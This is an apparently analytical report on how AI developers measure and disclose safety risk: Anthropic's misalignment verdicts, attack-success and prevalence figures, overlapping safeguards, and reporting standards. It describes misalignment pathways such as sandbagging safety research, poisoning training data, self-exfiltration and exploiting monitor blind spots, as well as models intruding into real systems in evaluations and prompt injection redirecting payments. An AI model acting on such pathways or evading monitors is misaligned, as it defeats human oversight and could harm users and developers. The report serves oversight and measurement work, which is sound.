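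| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement of probability or harm | Would safeguards limit a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

The analysis covers eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it directly. It could plant weaknesses in code or poison training data to help future models. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed inside Anthropic. It could also undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. Anthropic claims that this list is sufficient and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

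The safeguards in this argument work partly because a model would probably need many attempts to do lasting damage, and Anthropic would need to catch only one. If monitoring had an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt, it would have an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. But if the model always used the same blind spot in the monitoring, further attempts would not make it more likely to be caught.

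Most of the argument therefore depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade Anthropic's oversight. If they had this ability, finding no evidence of misalignment would mean little. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. It lists this possibility among the report's limitations, along with the possibilities that models may change suddenly as they grow and may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

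This dependence matters most in the middle row of the table. If a model were pervasively misaligned and Anthropic had missed it, whatever caused the miss would also make Anthropic's safeguards less likely to work. Mowshowitz rejects the "somewhat likely" in that row for this reason. The probability of undetected misalignment and the share of harm left unmitigated would both be higher than Anthropic thinks, so multiplying its estimates would understate the risk by more than either error would alone.

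Mowshowitz says Anthropic believed its claims supported a judgement of "very low" risk but chose "low" because it had become less certain. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes this uncertainty to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Mowshowitz argues that these incidents also weaken the case for Anthropic's monitoring, because the company noticed its own models' intrusions into real systems only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

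He also gives a simpler reason for rejecting "very low". Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

Anthropic applied the August verdict to Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that this model had the best scores yet on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit and was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic's tests found that Opus 5.5 behaves better than Opus 5. Its verdict was less favourable because Anthropic had become less confident in evidence that it uses for all its models, so the two verdicts do not rank the models' behaviour.

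### Who decides

Anthropic makes these judgements about its own products. The company says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep it to its public mission, has had the authority to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not request a review of the August report.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the part of the February report in which Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". METR had access to non-public material as well as the published text. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. The rating could still be correct, since the review found fault with the support given for it.

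METR and another outside group, Frontier Design, also tested Opus 5.5 before its release. Testing a model provides evidence for a verdict but does not show whether the verdict follows from that evidence.

### What the words leave open

A verdict in words can show the direction of a change in risk and roughly how worried a developer is, but it shows much less about the size of the change. In February, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". After Mythos Preview, it considered the risk higher than for earlier models but still "very low". With Fable 5, Anthropic kept the label "very low" but acknowledged that general availability opened new pathways to harm. The risk could therefore rise without a change in the label, and readers cannot tell whether the later move to "low" was larger or smaller than the rise in April.

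The same word can also describe different dangers. Anthropic calls the catastrophic risk from help with known chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible". Readers can't tell from that wording whether this risk is larger than the "low" risk of misalignment, or what period either covers. The period matters because a 1% chance of catastrophe per year becomes almost 10% over a decade, if it stays constant and the years are independent.

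A verdict also assumes that the safeguards cover the traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in that coverage. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks, but 5% of all dangerous requests bypass it. Almost 6% will get through, about six times as many as a test of the filter alone would suggest. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous users to seek a weapon, but a developer would have to estimate that difference separately. The August report also raised one of Anthropic's February risk verdicts, in hindsight, from "very low" to "low".

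### Working through one pathway

For a narrower danger than misalignment, a developer can write out the calculation that a verdict leaves implicit:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success with safeguards on × chance that a success leads to harm × severity.

In this hypothetical example, an agent pays a company's invoices, and attackers hide instructions in the invoices to redirect the money. All the figures below are invented. The developer is 90% confident that each true value lies between the low and high figures, and thinks it equally likely to be above or below the central one.

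| Factor | Low | Central | High | Expected yearly loss if only this factor varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | £10,000 to £40,000 |
| Chance of success with safeguards on | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | £10,000 to £40,000 |
| Chance that a success leads to a loss | 0.5% | 5% | 50% | £2,000 to £200,000 |
| Size of each loss | £1,000 | £2,000 | £4,000 | £10,000 to £40,000 |

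The central figures give 200 successful attacks, 10 losses and £20,000 lost a year. The yearly loss would be £250 if every factor were at its low value and £1.6 million if every factor were at its high value, but the four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong by that much in the same direction. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the yearly loss is about £1,500 to £270,000, a factor of 180.

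Most of this uncertainty is about how likely a successful attack is to cause a loss. That depends on whether the bank blocks the payment, whether an employee notices, and whether the attacker can move the money, and an attack test covers none of these. Measuring the attack success rate perfectly would narrow the range only from 180-fold to about 150-fold. Perfect knowledge of everything except the chance of a loss would still leave a 100-fold range. If the developer narrowed the chance of a loss to a fourfold range, like the other factors, the overall range would shrink to 16-fold, from £5,000 to £80,000. A study of what happens after successful attacks would therefore be more useful here than another thousand test attacks.

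Uncertainty also raises the expected loss. The range extends much further above £20,000 than below it, so the average over all the possibilities is about £60,000. If the developer became less sure of the chance of a loss but kept the same central figure, that average would generally rise. This is one way to defend Anthropic's decision to raise its verdict because of uncertainty alone, provided the worst possibilities are far worse than the central one.

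The calculation also goes wrong if the factors describe different attackers. Suppose experts make 1,000 of the 100,000 attempts, succeed 10% of the time, and turn half of those successes into losses. The other attackers succeed 0.1% of the time and turn 0.5% of their successes into losses. The overall success rate is still about 0.2%, but there are about 50 losses a year, almost all caused by experts. A developer who multiplied the 200 successes by the typical attacker's 0.5% would expect only one loss.

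### When two safeguards share a weakness

Developers often estimate the attack success rate with safeguards on by multiplying the failure rates of the individual safeguards. If two safeguards each miss 5% of attacks, and the misses are independent, both will miss 0.25% of attacks, or one in 400. But if the same attacks defeat both, the combined miss rate is still 5%.

| Share of attacks that beat one safeguard and also beat the other | Attacks that beat both |
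|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.25% |
| 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 5% |

The combined rate can also fall below 0.25% if a developer designs one safeguard to catch attacks the other misses. But safeguards trained on similar examples probably miss some of the same attacks, and a skilled attacker is more likely than a beginner to beat either one. Without evidence of how much the failures overlap, 0.25% is an optimistic estimate.

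To test whether two safeguards are independent, a developer has to run the same attacks against each one separately. If each safeguard misses 5% of attacks, about 50 out of 1,000 should beat the first. If the safeguards are independent, two or three of those 50 should also beat the second. If ten do, the combined miss rate is 1%, four times the 0.25% estimated by assuming independence.

Anthropic's browser evaluations tested the two layers of auto mode only together, so the results cannot confirm its claim that the layers fail independently. Auto mode protected all 11 scenarios in which attacks had succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking on, but that result would still have a 57% chance of occurring if both layers missed the same 5% of such scenarios.

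The results for Mythos 5 are more informative, because auto mode protected all 71 scenarios that broke without it. By the rule of three, the two layers together probably miss less than about 4% of scenarios like these. This is good evidence that auto mode works against the attacks in the test, but not that the layers are independent, because one excellent layer and one useless layer could produce the same result.

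The way safeguards connect also matters. To prevent cyber misuse of Opus 5, Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe, which sends anything suspicious to a classifier that decides whether to block it. The classifier never receives the attacks that the probe misses. If the probe misses 5% of attacks and the classifier wrongly clears 5% of those it receives, the pair misses 9.75%, almost twice as many as the probe alone would if it blocked everything it flagged. This arrangement presumably reduces false alarms and cost. "Two layers of protection" could describe this design, in which the miss rates roughly add, or one in which either layer can block an attack by itself and the miss rates multiply.

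### What the law requires

Anthropic uses one compliance framework for the EU's code of practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53. Of the two, the code comes closer to the engineering definition of risk. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, in words or numbers. In a report to the EU's AI Office, they must justify why the risks are acceptable, describe their safety margins, and explain what would invalidate the justification. The public may see only a summary.

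The code still allows the capability thresholds that Ziosi and colleagues describe. A signatory must define its levels of acceptable risk by what a model can do, but it can choose whether to include risk estimates in those definitions.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The law covers risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, but it does not require developers to give a probability for these risks.

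SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This rule could discourage developers from stating risk as a number, because a regulator would find it easier to challenge "one in 10,000 per year" than "low".

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been a direct test of the risk remaining after safeguards. Later amendments removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's disclosure rules.

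### Should developers publish numbers?

An author who states a probability as a number makes a specific claim that others can dispute. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes a scale on which "very unlikely" means a probability of no more than 10%. Few readers would be reassured if Anthropic meant the same when it called severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but many would be if it meant one in 100,000. Two people inside the company could also agree on the phrase while their probability estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

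The usual objection to giving a probability is that the number would be falsely precise. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind Anthropic describes, so any estimate would depend heavily on judgement. Readers would probably repeat the central figure and forget the range, which is part of the concern Ziosi and colleagues raise about numerical scores. The number would also be slow to correct from experience, because by the rule of three, three years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about one per year.

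This objection is strong against a single figure for misalignment risk but much weaker against a range. A developer who writes "between one in 10,000 and one in ten" does not claim precision, and readers can see how little the developer knows, which they could not tell from the word "low". For familiar dangers such as payment fraud, companies have enough data on attempts and losses to publish a useful range for the whole pathway.

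For misalignment, it is better to use numbers to forecast the intermediate steps, which happen often enough to check the forecasts. Anthropic could have estimated in advance how often its models would break into real systems during evaluations, and how many of those intrusions its monitoring would catch. The incidents it later disclosed would then have shown how accurate those estimates were. OpenAI's researchers looked for the cause of the error in their calculator-hacking forecast because they had written the forecast down.

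## What to report beside each number

Outsiders can check a published number only if they know what it counts, which model produced it and under what conditions. The developers and testers in the earlier cases differ widely in how much of this they disclose.

| | Opus 5, prompt injection in coding | Grok 4.5, jailbreak search | GPT-5.4, harassment | Mythos 5, AISI exercise | Opus 5, alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
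| Quantity | Attack success | Cost of attack success | Prevalence | Severity, with a count | Residual risk |
| Result | 0.56% | $58 | 46.6 per 100,000 | 21% of runs, no known harm | "Very low" |
| Numerator | Successful attempts | Dollars spent | Replies that break the policy | 9 runs with an unsanctioned action | None |
| Denominator | 8,000 attempts | 63 jailbreaks found | Replies, number not stated | 43 runs | None |
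| Budget | 200 attempts per scenario | 1,000 random combinations | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Judge and its error | Not stated | AI judge that missed 23.6% of successes and passed 2.3% of failures | Automatic labels, error not stated | AISI | Anthropic |
| Model version | Final snapshot, thinking on | Public interface | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
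| Safeguards | Off | On | Model's own training only | Developer's cyber filters off | On |
| Uncertainty | No interval | Several sets of assumptions | No interval | No comparison of models claimed | Words only |
| Date | Card of 24 July 2026 | July 2026 | Card of 5 March 2026 | July 2026 | Card of 24 July 2026 |

Only FAR.AI published error rates for its judge. The dates on the three system-card figures are publication dates, which don't show when the tests ran. The comparison of Generation Exploitation with GCG gave rates without the number of responses behind each one.

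### Model version and configuration

The same model can run in many configurations, and attack success can differ widely between them. Cisco's multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.3% of the time with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, reasoning is off by default, and Cisco's researchers found no sign of this kind of variation in any public benchmark or model card they reviewed. If a report names only "Grok 4.1 Fast", readers can't tell which setting was tested.

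Without safeguards, reasoning made Opus 4.8 more resistant to prompt injection in the coding test but less resistant in the browser test. If a report omits the reasoning setting, readers therefore can't correct for it by assuming that reasoning helps.

Averaging results over settings hides the differences between them. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 refused 93.75% of malicious computer-use tasks, which is the average of its results with and without thinking. The 85.71% for Mythos 5 was measured only with thinking. A user runs a model in one setting at a time, so the average may not match the refusal rate they get, and part of the gap between the two models could come from the difference in settings.

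The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, can contain safety rules. For computer use with GPT-5.4, OpenAI used the system prompt to set the policy on when the model must ask the user for confirmation, and it lets outside developers write their own version. A test under OpenAI's policy is therefore weak evidence about a product whose developer has changed that policy.

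In other tests, the effect of the system prompt is harder to see. Anthropic ran 120 simulated conversations about elections with each model. When it added the system prompt of its claude.ai app, the share of appropriate responses fell from 91% to 87% for Sonnet 5 and rose from 90% to 93% for Opus 4.8. The margins of error are 3 or 4 points, so both changes may be noise.

The tools available to a model determine where an attack can enter. GPT-5.4 resisted known prompt injections in email connectors better than its predecessor did, but resisted them slightly less well in function calls, which are the model's requests to other software. A single "prompt injection" score would have hidden this difference.

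A report should also name the snapshot, the saved state of the model at one point in its training. The outside groups Irregular and Apollo Research tested near-final versions of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI describes as representative. Their results are probably a good guide to the released model, but a late change in training could have altered the behaviour they measured.

Results in Anthropic's Opus 5 card come from the final snapshot with safeguards unless the card specifies otherwise, which it does fairly often. For example, the test of malicious coding requests left out additional safeguards that a product might have, and the test of political influence campaigns used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which had less training to refuse. Someone who copies a number from a table without the paragraph above it can easily attribute the number to the wrong configuration.

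The test date matters because a developer can change a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did when it introduced a second version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The company hosting the model matters too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, warns that providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. One cause is quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Evaluators can catch some of these problems by comparing a small sample of their results with the developer's published scores.

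### When the comparison changes between reports

In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI scores the latest versions of older models, so the figures for GPT-5.2 may differ slightly from those in GPT-5.2's own card. The newer figures help customers choose between the two models today, but they are less useful for measuring progress between launches, because any fixes to GPT-5.2 after its release make GPT-5.4's improvement look smaller. Printing GPT-5.2's launch figures beside the new ones would serve both purposes.

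Replacing a benchmark makes scores even harder to compare across releases. Anthropic retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and now reports Gray Swan's newer prompt-injection benchmark. That is a sound reason, since a test that every new model passes can't show which one is better. But readers can't compare scores on the retired benchmark with Opus 5's 2.0% on the new one. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 on the new benchmark, so readers can at least compare those models with Opus 5.

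When a new model is scored on a new test, readers need the older model's score on that test to tell whether the model or the test changed. Suppose the older model scored 2% on the old test and its successor scores 6% on the new one. If the older model scores 12% on the new test, the successor is half as vulnerable on that test, even though its reported score is three times as high. OpenAI provided this comparison before GPT-5.4, when it replaced its jailbreak benchmark with a harder multi-turn one and scored GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the new benchmark as well.

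It is harder to judge whether a developer is right to retire a test when its latest model has done badly on it. OpenAI measures how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. GPT-5.4 did substantially worse than GPT-5 in two groups of these tests, and OpenAI traced much of the fall to faults in the tests. It plans to leave the two evaluations responsible for the fall, Anti-Scheming and Memory, out of future system cards until it has better versions. OpenAI's explanation is detailed and may well be right, but readers will lose the series at the point where results got worse. OpenAI could avoid that by continuing to publish scores on the existing versions with a warning.

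OpenAI added this analysis to the card on 24 April, seven weeks after publication. Anyone who cites a system card should therefore give the date of the version they read.

Training data can also affect what a score means. OpenAI took both of its prompt-injection tests for GPT-5.4 from the same data it used for training, and warns that the results don't show how the model would handle new attacks. Without that warning, readers would take a high score as a sign of general resistance to prompt injection.

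### A minimum record

The record below has seven fields that all four quantities need and others that apply to only one.

| Field | Needed for | What to write |
|---|---|---|
| Result | All four | The numerator, denominator and unit, or the exact wording of a verdict and what it covers |
| Judge | All four | Who or what decided, and how often it is wrong in each direction |
| Configuration | All four | Snapshot, reasoning setting, system prompt, tools and host |
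| Safeguards | All four | The name of each one, and whether it was on |
| Uncertainty | All four | A range, and the unit that it treats as independent |
| Dates | All four | When the test ran or the traffic occurred, and when the result came out |
| Changes | All four | Any new benchmark, judge or overlap with training data since the last report |
| Threat model | Attack success | The attacker's goals, knowledge and access |
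| Attack budget | Attack success | Attempts, turns, money, expert hours, feedback and stopping rule |
| Counting rule | Attack success | One attempt, or the best of a stated number |
| Population | Prevalence | Whose use the sample covers, and who is left out |
| Sampling | Prevalence | Sample size, method and any weights |
| Scale | Severity | A definition and example for each level, and whether likelihood is included |
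| Person affected | Severity | The user or victim the assessor had in mind |
| Distribution | Severity | The number of failures at each level, and how far raters agree on the top one |
| Pathway and period | Residual risk | The route from attempt to harm, and the time covered |
| Exposure | Residual risk | The expected number of attempts or affected people |
| Chance of harm | Residual risk | How often a success leads to harm, and the evidence for it |
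| Safeguard coverage | Residual risk | Traffic that bypasses the safeguards, and how far their failures overlap |
| Review | Residual risk | Who checked the reasoning, and what they were able to see |

A residual-risk statement draws on attack success, harm prevalence and severity, so its full record should include the records for all three. Developers could link to those records instead of repeating them.

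The next table shows the record for two published results, using only what each developer's system card states. An empty cell means the card doesn't give that information, and a dash means the field doesn't apply.

| Field | Opus 5 browser test | GPT-5.4 harassment figure |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 0 of 129 scenarios broken | 46.6 violating replies per 100,000 |
| Sample size | 129 scenarios, ten attempts at each | |
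| Judge | A program in each environment | Automatic labels |
| Judge's error rates | | |
| Snapshot | Final | |
| Reasoning setting | Thinking on and off, with the same result | Thinking, effort level not given |
| System prompt | | |
| Tools | A browser, in Claude Cowork | |
| Safeguards | Auto mode, which combines probes with an action classifier | Only the model's own training |
| Interval | | |
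| Date of test or traffic | | "Recent" traffic |
| Date of publication | 24 July 2026 | 5 March 2026 |
| Overlap with training data | | |
| Threat model | Professional red-teamers hide an instruction that the agent always sees | – |
| Attack budget | Ten attempts per scenario, expert hours not given | – |
| Counting rule | At least one success in ten | – |
| Population | – | Conversations broadly representative of GPT-5.2 Thinking's traffic |
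| People left out | – | |
| Sampling method | – | GPT-5.4 rewrites the final reply, selection method not given |

A missing sample size matters more than a missing interval. Neither card gives an interval, but the browser result includes its sample size, so readers can calculate the 2.3% upper bound themselves. They can't do this for the harassment figure, because OpenAI doesn't give the sample size. If OpenAI sampled 100,000 independent replies, the 95% interval would be about 34 to 62 per 100,000. With a million, it would be about 42 to 51. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's printed figure of 99.9534% how precise the estimate is.

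The missing error rates also matter more for harassment. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 5,000, those errors would account for about 20 of the 46.6 violations, whereas the zero in the browser test could be wrong only if some attacks were missed.

OpenAI's later study of deployment simulation names its grader and lists the users it left out. But it forecasts 36.5 harassment violations per 100,000 for the same model, so at least part of its method must have differed from the card's. Readers can't safely use the study to fill in details missing from the card.

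### What existing standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. It was developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Developers who follow the standard report the threat model, the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs and the uncertainty. If an AI model graded the answers, they also report whether anyone compared its grades with those of human or other automatic graders. They must explain what result would have changed their conclusion and state how long their staff had to interpret the results before release.

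In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, three of STREAM's creators, scored OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 criteria. Eight criteria were fully met in at least one report, and another eight were only partly met. No report met the other seven even partly. These include giving an example question, describing in full how testers drew out the model's best performance, and stating what would prove the conclusion wrong.

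Individual tests were documented less fully than that combined score suggests. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 20 for o3 and 11 of 23 for Opus 4. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the scores reflect what developers chose to disclose, not whether they followed the standard. Reed and colleagues also picked reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so typical practice was probably worse.

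Leaving out the format of a test can hide a difference between models. On a test of virology skills, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the earlier o1, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which each question has one correct choice. When the test's creators asked both models to identify every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI reports several details of the kind that STREAM recommends. For one test of laboratory skills, it states that there were 108 questions and that the human comparison group was 19 scientists with PhDs and over a year of laboratory experience. OpenAI was already describing its changes to this test clearly in the o3 report, so that clarity can't be attributed to STREAM. The GPT-5.4 card gives no sample size for its harassment estimate, which shows that a developer can document capability tests in detail and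 still leave large gaps in what it reports about a prevalence figure.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted broader guidance, AI 800-2, for automated benchmarks of any kind. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft of 30 January 2026 as preliminary and voluntary. In the draft's section on results, NIST asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share evaluation details and qualify their claims. It also encourages them to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals.

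Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should also report the distribution of failure severity and the worst outcomes. The researchers ran each task five times on agents built on 14 models. Their proposal would add severity to a framework that mostly covers averages.

For error bars, a companion NIST report, AI 800-3, recommends generalised linear mixed models. In a simple version of this method, the chance p that a model succeeds on question j in one try follows

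log[p / (1 − p)] = a + bⱼ.

Here a reflects the model's overall ability and bⱼ is how much easier or harder question j is than average. The method treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, so it can separate variation between questions from variation between repeated tries at the same question. In tests on 22 models, NIST found that the method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

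The same method suits prompt-injection tests, with scenarios in place of questions, because it accounts for the clustering that made 2,800 computer-use attempts only as informative as fewer than 200 independent ones. But it can't make up for missing evidence. When every success comes from a single scenario out of 14, the interval depends heavily on how much the scenarios are assumed to vary in difficulty.

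The International Network built its July guide on NIST's draft. The guide recommends that evaluators document the model version, provider, reasoning effort and safeguards, check AI judges against human judgements on a representative sample, and report uncertainty. But it excludes tests of safeguards, agents, and how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and STREAM excludes red teaming. Most of this field's attack success and prevalence figures are therefore outside the scope of the guides that would be most useful for reporting them.

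*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on what evaluators disclose. It covers about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models and checks them for basic settings, such as how the model sampled its answers. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had reported the same result, the developers' records contained none of the settings and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6%. Some of the missing details may exist in documents outside the collection, but a reader comparing scores within it would not see them.

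A report has to give the sample size for each category beside its success rate, and any threshold for acting on that rate has to account for chance. According to Help Net Security, Cisco wants companies to publish success rates by attack strategy and to hold back a deployment if certain categories worsen by 3 points. Suppose a category has 100 independent prompts and attacks succeed on 20% of them. Two tests of an unchanged model could easily differ by 11 points, so a 3-point rule would often block a release because of chance alone.

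### Would fuller disclosure help attackers?

A developer would help attackers by publishing its successful attacks, the exact wording of its classifier's policy, or which layer blocked each attempt. The UK AI Security Institute's testers had some of this information when they found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. The objection is right about these details, but the minimum record doesn't require them. A judge's error rate, a sample size or a test date would be almost no help to an attacker.

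It is harder to decide how precisely to report the attack budget, because attackers can use the figure too. If developers report that experts took ten minutes to jailbreak one model and seven hours to jailbreak another, attackers can see which is easier to break. Developers could instead publish a coarse range, such as "less than a day of expert work", but that range would cover both models and hide a 42-fold difference from customers as well as attackers. Narrower ranges are more useful to both groups.

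Delaying publication works best for a specific weakness that the developer can fix. Delaying the whole record for long would make it much less useful, because the model may already have been replaced. Anthropic replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 within about two months. The configuration, dates and sample sizes can be published with the result, while the details of an attack are withheld until the developer has blocked it. Even then, publishing those details may help someone find a similar attack.

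When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing a statement from it in the public report. Developers already hold much of this material. For example, OpenAI describes its account of GPT-5.4's cyber safeguards as a public summary of a fuller internal report, which contains information that attackers could use. Giving that report to an independent body would take little extra writing.

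The auditor's statement should list the fields checked and any disagreements, so that readers can judge how much the audit covered. METR was similarly specific when it criticized one verdict in Anthropic's February risk report. Confirming only that a full record exists would add little. Readers must still trust the auditor, so the statement should also disclose who chose and paid the auditor.

Publishing example questions raises a similar concern, because developers can train on a published test. Reed and colleagues suggest releasing a single question, with dangerous details removed if necessary. This shows readers what kind of task the model was given and keeps the rest of the test private.

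### The cost of keeping a record

Companies produce system cards under commercial pressure, and extra fields take time. Most of the configuration fields add little work, because the International Network already advises evaluators to log them during each run. Measuring the judge's errors takes longer. If a person needs five minutes to label a response, the 200 labels in Lee and colleagues' example would take about 17 hours, and testers should repeat the exercise for each model. That is a small amount of work for a company that uses 700,000 GPU hours on one automated search for jailbreaks, but it could be a serious burden for a university group.

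The International Network doesn't say what a tester with few resources should report first. The denominator, configuration, safeguards and dates are the useful fields that take the least effort to report, so testers have little excuse for omitting them. The judge's error rates should come next when the reported rate is low. A small group without the resources to label responses and measure those error rates can still publish the responses for others to check, provided they contain nothing dangerous.

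Reuel and colleagues warn that separate forms duplicate the work of writing a system card, and that developers have not widely adopted them in the past. Their own tool therefore fills in records automatically from public sources and accepts incomplete records. This removes much of the clerical work, but the tool can't recover unpublished details, such as the sample size behind the 46.6, which only OpenAI can supply.
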